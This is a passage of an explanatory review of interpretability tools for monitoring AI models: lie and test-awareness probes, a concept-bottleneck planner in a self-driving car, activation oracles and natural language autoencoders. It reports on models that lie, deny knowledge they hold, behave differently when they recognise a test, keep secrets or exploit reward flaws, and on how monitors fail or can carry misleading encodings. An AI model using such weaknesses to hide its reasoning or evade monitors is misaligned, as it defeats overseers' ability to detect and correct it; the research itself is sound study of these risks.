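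A second probe did somewhat better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.65 on the trained liars. After each answer, the researchers asked the model "did you lie?", and the probe read the activations at the model's yes or no. A separate language model that read the liars' written reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only lies in which the hidden belief was visible in that reasoning.

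A probe with a high AUROC can still make a poor alarm, even without such a change of setting. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification by AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. The study replayed records of Google's Gemini through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read that model's activations. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but at a false-alarm rate of 2% on neutral turns, it detected 57% of the records with falsification. Halving the false-alarm rate to 1% cut detections by two-thirds, to 19%.

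The worst result concerns models that deny knowledge they have. Liars' Bench, a collection of lies by four open models, includes cases in which a model claims not to know the answer to a hazardous question although earlier tests showed that it did. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark's standard probe, which reads layer 20 of Llama 3.3 70B, has an AUROC of 0.12 on these lies. When a lie is compared with an honest answer, the probe gives the honest answer the higher score about 88% of the time. Reversing the probe would raise the AUROC to 0.88, but an operator would need labelled lies of this kind to know to reverse it. A probe trained the same way at the model's middle layer usually scored these lies above honest answers, but it flagged none of them because they all scored below the benchmark's threshold.

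### Evaluation awareness and the position of the reading

Developers test a model before release and assume that it will behave similarly in use. The assumption fails if the model behaves better because it recognises that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) looks for this recognition in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters.

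They built their probe from 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one contained wording such as "You are talking to a real user" and the other contained wording such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They subtracted the activations for the evaluator version from those for the user version and averaged the 16 differences, instead of using logistic regression. The average is a direction along which prompts from ordinary use should score high and test prompts should score low. They then scored 100 real user prompts and 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to say false things.

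At the last token of the prompt, the probe had an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of every model, while random directions stayed near 0.5. In Nemotron3-49B, however, only the first few layers were useful, with an AUROC of about 0.8, and the rest were close to chance. The best layers were deeper in the other five models.

The researchers then averaged Nemotron's scores over all the tokens in each prompt. From the middle layers onwards, the AUROC was now about 0.3, so the scores separated the two groups but in the wrong direction, with the test prompts scoring more like ordinary use. A threshold set on two other benchmarks, one of school mathematics and one of common misconceptions, gave accuracy below chance on MASK. An operator who had checked only the last token at a middle layer would have concluded that Nemotron's internal state did not differ between the two groups, while one who averaged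 over tokens could have mistaken test prompts for ordinary use. Heidari and colleagues don't know the cause, but suggest that Nemotron's training may spread the signal over more of the prompt.

They also compared the readings with the models' responses. Each model responded three times to 1,000 MASK prompts, and GPT-5.4 rated the text from 0 (no sign that the model recognized a test) to 3 (the model changed its answer because of the test). For every model, at least 93.9% of the responses received a 0. The rank correlation between a prompt's probe score and its rating stayed below 0.19 at every layer, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For four of the six models, this correlation was weaker than the strongest one from random directions.

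The probe did not predict when a model would mention being in a test. This is limited evidence against the probe, because all 1,000 prompts came from a benchmark, leaving no ordinary prompts for the probe to distinguish from them, and so few ratings were above 0 that any correlation would be hard to find. Adding the test-like direction to the activations gave a clearer result. It raised the average rating in three of the four models tested, by about 0.2 points in one and 1.5 in another, so the direction can influence what a model says about tests.

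### Learning the topic or wording instead

Logistic regression uses whatever separates the labelled groups. In *Rift* (2026), a probe for lies trained on one subject, such as history, had a perfect AUROC of 1.000 on others. But every prompt that produced a lie began with an invitation to play a fiction game, and every honest prompt was a short, direct question. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the invitation. Testing on other subjects could not reveal this, because the invitation stayed the same.

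The remedy is to vary the property and the wording separately. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, did this for probes that distinguish tests from ordinary use. Such probes usually learn from benchmark questions and user chats, which also differ in layout. Devbunova added the two missing combinations, user requests rewritten as benchmark questions and test material in conversational form, and measured how often probes on Llama 3.1 8B classified each group as a test:

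| Prompts | Probe trained on the usual two groups | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test material | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User chats | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User chats rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual training had produced a probe that detected benchmark layout rather than style. Rewriting the chats in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect. The second probe's success should be treated with some caution, because the conversational tests were opening lines from a single set of dialogues. These are only a stand-in for real tests, and a probe trained on that set could have learned to recognise it. Heidari and colleagues reduced the problem by using pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic, although the prompts they tested the probe on still differed in all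 three.

Von Klinski and colleagues applied a similar check to lie detectors. They had three models answer factual questions both normally and while playing characters who reject the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. A probe could separate the two sets of answers just by detecting the instruction to play a character, so the researchers placed both the true and the false answer after the same character instruction.

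In another test, the true answer broke an instruction and the false one obeyed it. For example, when the instruction was to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, the two possible answers were "(13)" and "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe tended to rate the false answers as more truthful.

| What the probe was trained on | Different instructions | Same character instruction | True answer breaks an instruction |
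|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" (Cooney and colleagues) | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| True and false facts, some with an order to answer wrongly (von Klinski and colleagues) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Many of the older probes had partly learned to detect disobedience, since a model trained to be honest normally breaks a rule when it lies. The last probe avoids this because its training data include cases where the model must give a wrong answer to obey. Its perfect score shows that this correction fixed the intended problem, but other hidden cues probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on this test and two similar ones, but only 0.17 when both answers followed the same character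 instruction.

Whether a probe should flag false statements that a model makes while playing a character depends on the operator's purpose. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as its default assistant, because a false claim can harm users whatever role the model is playing. Cooney and colleagues caution that a model may sincerely adopt a character's false belief during role-play, in which case its statement would not be a lie under their definition.

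Another easy check is to measure how well the visible wording alone identifies lies. Nearly all the lies about hazardous knowledge in Liars' Bench are denials. Al Zami and colleagues found that noting whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.92, without using any activations. They therefore compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Llama was lying in 78 of these and honest in 112. At the middle layer, directions built from deceptive and honest role-play separated the lies from the honest replies no better than random directions did.

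They then built a direction for whether the model knows the answer. They used 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded details of real places, and wrote the same denial after each so that the reply's wording could not show which kind of question it followed. This direction separated lies from identical honest denials on two of the four models and narrowly on a third. However, the questions still differed, and a classifier given only their text could tell the two sets apart 95% of the time.

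### Wrong labels

A probe can be no better than its training examples, and errors in the test labels also distort its measured accuracy. Researchers can check the labels by having people label some of the examples again or by inserting errors at known locations. Obeso and colleagues, who used Claude as a labeller, did both. A person agreed with Claude's labels on 84% of 50 details. When the team inserted 904 false details into Wikipedia passages, Claude found 81% of them but also marked 16% of the unchanged details as false. If one detail in five were false, a labeller with those error rates would mark 29% of all details as false, and only 56% of those would actually be false.

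Labels for lies are harder to check because they depend on what the model believes. Some cases in Liars' Bench count as lies because the model answered a question correctly in neutral settings and wrongly under pressure. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key, and it disagreed with the key in 34% of the supposed lies by Llama 3.3 70B. In some of these cases, Llama may have answered correctly but been labelled as lying because the key was wrong. Human spot checks suggested that about a third of the underlying questions might be mislabelled.

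A model that has learned to deny something may not actually believe it. Researchers can test this by creating a situation where the belief would affect the model's output, without asking about it, as the French translation does for the user's gender. An earlier model, trained by other researchers to treat its user as a woman, assumed the user was a man in 23% of such situations. In Cooney and colleagues' versions, the intended belief appeared in 60% of cases for one Qwen model and 78% for the other.

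When a language model supplies the labels, its instructions can greatly change the result. Heidari and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate the same responses again, from 0 to 100 and with looser definitions. For the fully trained versions of Olmo 3, an open model family, the share of responses rated as showing any sign of test awareness rose from 3–6% to 57–67%. The researchers read 80 of the responses on which the two ratings differed most, and only four mentioned a test. Most of the others discussed the role the model had to play, which the looser rating had counted as awareness.

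### Cases unlike the training examples

A probe that has learned the right property from correct labels can still fail under distribution shift. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained only on short trivia answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, no matter how many short examples were used. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 on short ones, so the long examples were worth collecting even though they were harder and more expensive to obtain.

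To expose this weakness, researchers need to leave entire categories of cases out of training and test on those, because a random sample of held-back examples will resemble the training data. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on long prompts and unseen attempts to bypass the safeguards. They also set the alarm threshold on data separate from the test set. Tuning it on the test cases would have made the error rates look better than an operator could expect in service.

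Results should also be reported separately for each type of case. *Grounding Probes* reports a score of 0.894 when all its tasks are pooled, but an average of 0.859 when each task is scored separately. Hallucinations were more common in some tasks than in others, so a probe could raise its pooled score by detecting which task a case came from. That would not help an operator whose service performs only one task.

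Changing one condition at a time can show why a probe fails. Cooney and colleagues used a written instruction to make an ordinary Qwen model hide its belief about the user's gender, as the trained model does. The probe based on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method could not detect this kind of lie in either model, and its performance was near chance even with the instruction. The "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the instructed model and did much worse on the trained one, which suggests that the additional training caused the drop.

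When developers update a model, they train it further, so the operator needs a new probe and a new baseline. According to *Grounding Probes*, saving a new model's activations takes less than an hour on one high-end graphics processor. Repeating the checks on wording, labels and unfamiliar cases takes longer because people have to assemble the examples.

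## Routing decisions through named concepts: a test in a self-driving car

Even an accurate probe may measure something that doesn't affect the model's decision. One remedy is to make the decision depend on the readout. The network first estimates a set of named properties, called concepts, such as whether there is a stopped vehicle ahead. It then makes its decision using only those estimates. Researchers call this design a concept bottleneck.

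Researchers at MIT and Motional, a company that develops self-driving cars, put a bottleneck of this kind, called the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), into a real car and showed the concepts to the safety driver. The preprint *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) first described the network. *Nature* published the work in September 2026 with different user studies. The figures here for driving and concept classification come from the preprint.

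### Concept bottlenecks before CW-Net

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) gave the design its name, although researchers had already built similar models for particular applications. A bottleneck model for recognising birds might estimate from a photograph whether the bird has yellow legs and blue wings, then use those two estimates to identify it as a barn swallow. Each training photograph needs labels for the concepts as well as the species.

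Developers can train the two halves in three ways. In independent training, the second half learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, it learns from the first half's estimates, including its mistakes. In joint training, both halves learn together by minimising a weighted sum of the errors on concepts and on final answers.

A bottleneck lets a person set a concept by hand, either to correct a wrong estimate or to give the model a hint. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who indicates that an X-ray shows bone spurs before the model processes the image. In the 2020 experiments, correcting wrong concepts substantially improved accuracy. In a network that outputs its concepts and its answer side by side, changing a concept would not change the answer.

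The original method trains the whole network with concept labels, which are expensive. Later versions keep an already trained network and insert a concept layer near its end, as CW-Net does.

### Inside CW-Net

The planner is the part of a self-driving car's software that decides where the car should go next. Motional's experimental planner is a neural network that compares candidate trajectories, which are possible paths over the next few seconds, gives each a score and picks the best. The researchers changed it in four steps:

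1. They froze the network up to its last layer, so that further training could not alter it.
2. They replaced the last layer with a classifier that estimates the probability of each concept, such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle".
3. They added a new scoring layer that receives only these probabilities.
4. They trained the two new parts to match the concept labels and to reproduce the old planner's choices.

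According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the training data contained 130 million examples of driving scenes, each with several labelled concepts. If h is the list of activations that reaches the end of the frozen network, the change looks like this:

old planner: scores = S(h)

CW-Net: c = C(h), then scores = S′(c)

S is the old last layer, C is the concept classifier, c is the list of probabilities it outputs, and S′ is the new scoring layer. The information in h can affect the choice of trajectory only by changing c.

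Suppose, with invented numbers, that the new layer gives "continue" a fixed score of 1 and "brake" a score of 3 times the stopped-vehicle probability plus 2 times the cyclist probability. If those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.005, "brake" scores 2.71 and the planner chooses it. If an engineer sets the stopped-vehicle probability to 0, the score for "brake" drops to 0.01 and the planner chooses "continue". The stopped-vehicle reading therefore caused the choice to brake.

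CW-Net's readings are faithful in this sense because the planner computes its scores from them. But this holds only for the wrapped planner, a new planner that imitates the original. The original never computed S′, and it could use everything in h, including information that fits none of the concepts. Two planners can choose the same trajectory through different computations, just as two language models can both answer "Sweden". MIT News reports that CW-Net leaves the original model unaltered, which is true of the frozen layers. But an engineer who wants to explain the original planner's decisions still has to infer the explanation from a copy.

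### Whether the concepts mean what their labels say

Kenny and colleagues found that imitating the old planner changed driving performance by less than 1%. That matters to a company deciding whether to use the method, since it wouldn't want to make its cars drive worse to get explanations. The figure doesn't by itself show that the explanations are right, even though one might expect a planner with the wrong concepts to drive worse.

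Experiments on image classifiers show why this doesn't follow. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) inserted layers whose "concepts" were meaningless random mixtures of the activations. With enough of these concepts, the classifiers were nearly as accurate as they were without a bottleneck. On a standard set of photographs, layers built from real concept names did only marginally better than random layers of the same size.

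A small case shows how this is possible. Take two activations, 3 and 4, and two random mixtures of them:

0.3 × 3 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.5

0.8 × 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 0.4

A later layer that receives 4.5 and 0.4 can solve the two equations and recover 3 and 4. It can then compute the same result as the original network, even if a display labels the two mixtures "wing colour" and "beak length".

The researchers also tested concept layers on artificial images of coloured, textured shapes, for which they knew every true concept. They classified the images from the concepts twice, once with a final layer that had learned how to use the concept estimates and once with the correct rule for turning true concepts into answers.

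| How the concept layer learned | Accuracy of the concepts | Final accuracy, learned layer | Final accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of image | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| True labels, visually different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Labels from an automatic object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned layer reached 100% in every row, so its accuracy did not show whether the concepts were right. In the last row, the correct rule did little better than guessing, which would give about 3%. Random labelling errors did little harm because they averaged out during training, but consistent errors, such as marking a boat wherever there is water, taught the layer the wrong concept. CW-Net's scoring layer also learned how to use the concepts, so its good driving does not prove that the concepts are right.

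A concept layer can also carry information that its labels don't describe, which researchers call leakage. For example, a planner might have no concept for a wet road, even though its braking should depend on whether the road is wet. Training might then lead the classifier to output 0.010 for "close to cyclist" on a dry road and 0.014 on a wet one. The scoring layer can magnify that difference so that the car brakes earlier in the rain, while the safety driver sees 1% in both cases. An early study, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), examined which parts of an image influenced each concept and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image.

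Researchers have several tests for leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so the labels no longer match the images, and retrains the model. If the model still classifies well, the concept layer must be passing on information other than the concepts. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the model's concept estimates with the true values. This should improve the answers, but in one earlier method it made them worse, because overwriting the estimates also removed the extra information they carried.

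Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is worth having. A list of concepts is nearly always incomplete, and a model restricted to that list will make avoidable mistakes. A classifier without a concept for scales, for example, will struggle to recognise reptiles. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore proposes training models to stay accurate when people correct their concepts, even if some other information gets through. That would suit a radiologist who supplies hints. But a safety driver uses the display to work out why the car is braking, and the display omits any leaked information. Even without leakage, the display cannot show a hazard that is missing from the list of concepts.

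A team at MIT took the opposite approach and narrowed the bottleneck. Its image classifiers can use only five concepts for each prediction, partly to keep unwanted information out, MIT News reports in *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions*. Models without a bottleneck are still more accurate.

### What a lit concept is worth

Comparing the concept readings with labelled scenes is a more direct check. Kenny and colleagues report an accuracy of 54%, a detection rate (recall) of 77% and a precision of 23%, so when the classifier reported a concept, the concept was absent about three times out of four.

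To see what this means for someone watching the display, treat the three figures as if they came from a single pool of 1,000 readings. They then fit together in only one way, apart from rounding:

| | Concept present | Concept absent | All readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier reports it | 126 | 423 | 549 |
| Classifier does not | 38 | 413 | 451 |
| Total | 164 | 836 | 1,000 |

Without the display, the chance that the concept is present is about 16%. That chance rises only to 23% when the display shows the concept as lit, and falls to about 8% when it is unlit. A classifier that never reported the concept would be right 84% of the time, far more often than this one, but it would be useless. The real figures vary between concepts, and the display shows probabilities, so a 95% reading may deserve more trust than one that barely counts as positive. Even so, the driver should treat a lit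 concept as a reason to look again at the road.

False readings also do more harm in a bottleneck than in a probe. When a probe for stopped vehicles raises a false alarm, the display is wrong but the car drives as before. In CW-Net, the same false reading goes into the scoring layer and can make the planner brake. The explanation "the planner braked because of a stopped vehicle" would then be faithful to the planner's computation even though no stopped vehicle was there.

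### Three road tests

Motional ran CW-Net in one of its cars with an experienced safety driver at the wheel. Tomov explains in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026) that the company chose an early version of its planner with known gaps, so the readings had something to reveal. In all three situations in the preprint, the driver's first explanation of the car's behaviour was plausible but wrong.

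The driver thought a drop-off zone was affecting the car, but the concept classifier's readings pointed to the parked cars. For this test, the researchers used a variant in which the classifier runs in parallel with the planner and does not influence it. The classifier was therefore acting as an ordinary probe, and an engineer would need a further test, such as moving the parked cars, to show that they caused the behaviour.

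The car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although the road ahead was clear. The researchers removed the cone and the car still stopped, so the driver's explanation was wrong. Tomov writes that the planner was hallucinating a vehicle based on its training data.

This is the best demonstration of what a bottleneck adds, because the false concept was part of the planner's calculation. It doesn't show whether the original planner represented a vehicle that did not exist or the new classifier misread normal activations. Engineers could test this by running the old planner, with its original last layer, on a recording of the same approach. If it also produced a plan to stop, the fault probably lay in the frozen part of the network. They could also replay the recording through CW-Net with the stopped-vehicle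 concept set to zero and check whether it then produced a plan to drive on.

The car stopped safely every time it approached a cyclist, so the driver reasonably assumed that it was stopping for the cyclist. But the reading for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed and became more careful around the cyclist.

Later analysis showed that this caution was justified. The car's perception software had detected the cyclist, but the engineers had not set up the experimental planner to receive information about cyclists. The planner chose trajectories that would have ended in a collision, and a separate set of backup rules stopped the car. An observer who judged the planner by the car's behaviour would have thought it had worked well.

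MIT News credits the explanations with revealing that the planner was not set up to detect cyclists. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* gives a more careful account, in which the low reading prompted caution and investigators established the cause afterwards. The difference matters because a low reading can have at least two causes. The planner may not detect the cyclist, or it may respond to the cyclist while the classifier misses the response.

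The second possibility is hard to dismiss because the cyclist classifier performed poorly in the preprint's evaluation. It detected only 42% of the scenes labelled as containing a nearby cyclist, so one would expect it to miss a nearby cyclist more often than not. Its precision was 0.00 to two decimal places, which means that fewer than one in 200 of its positive readings were correct.

The two explanations may also be connected. If the planner receives no information about cyclists, its activations can contain only indirect hints of them, such as the kind of street where people cycle, and a classifier trained on those activations has little evidence to learn from. Poor scores for one concept, when the others do well, could then be a useful warning that the planner is missing information. But a shortage of cyclists in the training data could also cause poor scores, so engineers have to check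 the planner's inputs to tell which it is.

### The backup rules that hid the fault

Lab2Car, the software that stopped the car for the cyclist, lets engineers test unfinished planners on real roads. It treats the planner's trajectory as a rough sketch (Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024, *Lab2Car*). It works out how far the car can safely move forwards and to each side, given the map and the predicted movements of other road users. Then it computes a smooth trajectory that stays close to the sketch within those limits. If the planner's trajectory would hit a cyclist, the limits make the car stop first.

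The same team measured how much of a planner's bad driving Lab2Car can hide. In 1,602 simulated scenarios with a different learned planner, the car had 0.057 front collisions per scenario when it simply followed the planner's trajectory. With the full set of limits it had 0.008, about a seventh as many, but it also drove 136 metres on average instead of 215. On a private track, the planner was equally bad whether or not the rules covered moving obstacles, but the safety driver had to take over twice when they didn't and never for safety reasons when they did.

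Heim and colleagues recommend two ways to uncover such faults. Engineers can compare the path the planner sketched with the path the car took, or replay a recorded scene in simulation with the rules switched off. Either check would probably have exposed the cyclist problem, and neither needs concept labels or a classifier. A dashboard could also show the gap between the two paths as the car drives. This seems more useful than a concept display for a driver who only wants to know whether the planner or the backup is keeping the car safe. But the gap does not show what the planner got wrong, which a concept display can help identify.

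In the cyclist test, the car braked although no concept had triggered it. This also limits the faithfulness claim, since Tomov writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it and the system can name that concept. CW-Net's readings explain only the planner's choice of trajectory. Other software can then change what the car does, and the driver needs to know when that has happened.

### Whether the display helped people

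For the preprint, Kenny and colleagues also tested the explanations on 120 people online, using scripted versions of the events. Participants rated how far they agreed with the safety driver's original explanation, which was plausible but wrong. Average agreement was 3.37 among those who saw the concept readings and 5.46 among those who did not.

But in every event, the driver was wrong and the display pointed to a better answer. Someone who believed whatever the display showed would have done as well as someone who weighed it carefully. Given a precision of 23%, participants should also have faced cases where the driver was right and the concept was false. Without those, the experiment cannot show whether people learned when to trust the readings. The experiment also covered very few situations, all with one planner, and the researchers dropped a fourth event.

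The Rundown reports that one of the studies in *Nature* tested how well nine Motional experts and 30 people without such expertise could predict what the car would do. Another, with 99 participants, compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. This is a fairer test than comparing them with no information, since any extra information might make people pay closer attention. Participants predicted the car's behaviour better with the concepts, including during surprising events. But a person was driving the car in this study's recordings, which were made on public roads, so they did not show the planner failing while in control.

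None of this shows that a driver would notice a warning in time. In the cone and cyclist tests the car stopped repeatedly, so the driver had several chances to compare the display with the road. The researchers note on their project page that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities and that a finished display must not distract them. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 28 metres in the two seconds a driver might need to look down, find the right concept and work out what 1% means.

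## Translating activations into sentences

A probe tests for one thing that someone chose in advance, and the display in the self-driving car could show only the concepts on its list, so both can miss failures that nobody anticipated. For example, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, investigated this with a tool that turns activations into short English descriptions. In one conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, and before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They suspected that the model's training data paired English translations of foreign prompts with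 answers left in the original language, and they later found such examples.

A translator is any readout that produces free text about activations. It can describe something nobody thought to look for, such as "this user is really Russian", which an engineer would probably not have thought to train a probe for. But translators are themselves language models, and they can write fluent descriptions that the activations don't support, which are called confabulations.

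### Sparse autoencoders and their labels

Before translators, researchers looked for unexpected content by splitting activations into many small parts and labelling each part. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation h as a sum of a few features from a large set:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is the direction the autoencoder has learned for a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature in h. Training rewards a close match to h but penalises using many features, so nearly all the strengths are zero. Suppose h is (3, 4) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The sum 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) reproduces h with two features, but training favours 5 × (0.6, 0.8), which reproduces it with one.

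The features come without names, so researchers collect the passages in which a feature is strongest, and a person or a language model writes a phrase that fits them. Researchers can check the phrase by having another model predict, from the phrase alone, how strong the feature will be in new passages.

A well-labelled feature may still have little effect on what the model does. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied how GPT-2 small, an old and very small model, chooses between two names at the end of a sentence. Fifteen features each responded strongly to one particular name. The model still chose the right name in 98% of prompts with all fifteen removed.

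An operator given a list of labels must also work out what the features have in common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. The sparse autoencoder revealed separate habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but had no feature for the idea that connected them. A sentence can express such an idea even if nobody has a label for it.

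### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned a copy of a model to answer questions about the original's activations. An operator uses the copy, called an oracle, in four steps:

1. Run the original model on some text and save its activations at one layer.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle with one placeholder token for each saved activation, followed by a question.
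3. After the oracle's second layer, add each saved activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder.
4. Let the oracle write its answer in the ordinary way.

Activations from different layers can differ greatly in size, so the third step rescales them. If g is the oracle's own activation and v is the saved one, the new activation is

g + |g| × v / |v|

For g = (3, 4), which has length 5, and v = (0, 2), this gives (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). The added vector has the same direction as the saved activation v and always has the same length as g.

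The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about hidden instructions in a conversation, such as an order to talk like a pirate. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest the oracle predicts the words just before or after where the activations came from. For a model with 8 billion parameters, training took 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

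Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models that keep secrets. Some of these models give hints about a secret word that they have learned never to write and that does not appear in the prompt. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used internal access. With models that secretly follow encoded instructions, it was right in 59% of cases, compared with 52%. However, on one of the three kinds of secret, the oracle did worse than a method that needs no activations, which starts a sentence such as "The secret is" and lets the model finish it.

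The wording of a question can cause an oracle to answer incorrectly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and found that simple rewording changed their scores by as much as 10 percentage points. When they asked one oracle why a model had given a certain answer to a request about bypassing electronic locks, it gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

### Predictive concept decoders

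An operator can't tell which part of the activations an oracle's answer is based on. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) made the answer traceable by passing the information through a short list of concepts. An encoder scores each token's activations against 32,768 learned concepts and keeps only the 16 strongest. A decoder, which is another adapted copy of the model, receives those concepts and a question and writes the answer. Because the encoder never receives the question, the selection of concepts can't depend on it. The decoder gets all its information about the activations from the list.

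The researchers first train the encoder and decoder together on web text cut into three short pieces. The original model reads the first two pieces, the encoder compresses its activations from the second, and the decoder predicts the third. This step needs no labelled data. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what the model has assumed about its user, such as whether the user is married. They left gender and age out of this training, but the decoder eventually answered questions about them as well as a decoder with access to the full activations.

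In one example, the original model refused harmful requests and typically cited the user's safety. The decoder's answers cited legal liability instead, and the researchers found that some of the active concepts had labels about liability. This supports the decoder's answers, but the model doesn't depend on the listed concepts the way the planner in CW-Net does, so it may have refused for another reason. A stronger test would be to suppress the liability concepts in the model and check whether it still refuses.

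The labels can be puzzling. When the model assumed a user was male, the active concepts included the names "Jeff" and "Luis". An operator might guess the connection, but might just as easily conclude that the conversation was about someone called Luis.

### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles and concept decoders both wait for a question. A natural language autoencoder, the tool behind the Russian example, needs none. It consists of two adapted copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a description of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces a list of numbers, ĥ, which should be as close as possible to h. Training reduces the squared error between them:

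error = |h − ĥ|²

Suppose an activation h is (0.6, 0.8) and the reconstructor produces (0.8, 0.6) from its description. The error is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If the average of all activations is (0.2, 0.4), guessing that average would give an error of 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. Using the description therefore removes three quarters of the error, since 1 − 0.08/0.32 = 0.75. Researchers compute the same share with errors averaged over many activations and call it the fraction of variance explained. A score of 0 means the reconstructions are no better than guessing the average, and a score of 1 means they are perfect.

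Training corrects the reconstructor's numbers directly and uses reinforcement learning for the verbaliser. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to a smaller reconstruction error more likely.

An unadapted copy of the model writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word, so the verbaliser and the reconstructor both need a warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and guess what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each. They trained the verbaliser to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses. After the warm start, the fraction of variance explained was typically 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

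Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, researchers can also edit a description and test whether the edit changes the model's behaviour. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ends "had to grab it". It normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", rebuilt activations from the old and new descriptions, and added a scaled version of the difference to the model's own activation. When the scale was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd, but the result is evidence that the description had captured a plan the model was using.

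### Good reconstruction with false sentences

The training error depends only on how well the verbaliser and reconstructor work together. Suppose the verbaliser of the bank's chatbot started swapping the words "genuine" and "invented", and the reconstructor learned to swap them back. The rebuilt activations and the training error would stay the same, but a reviewer would read that an invented loan term was genuine.

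Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves this in general. Let V be the verbaliser, R the reconstructor, and s any one-to-one way of exchanging texts for other texts. If the verbaliser writes s(V(h)) and the reconstructor first undoes the exchange, the result is

R(s⁻¹(s(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

No reconstruction score, however high, can therefore guarantee that the descriptions mean what a reader takes them to mean.

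In practice, the warm start keeps the verbaliser's descriptions close to ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse. This suggests that their tools relied little on a private code, although a description in plain English can still be false.

Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, showed how little the training does to prevent this. They trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One had the usual warm start, and the other was warm-started on statements Claude wrote that were related to each passage but false. For an advertisement about Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged how many of the finished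 autoencoders' claims fitted the text.

| | Usual warm start | Warm start with false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims judged plausible after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims judged plausible at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

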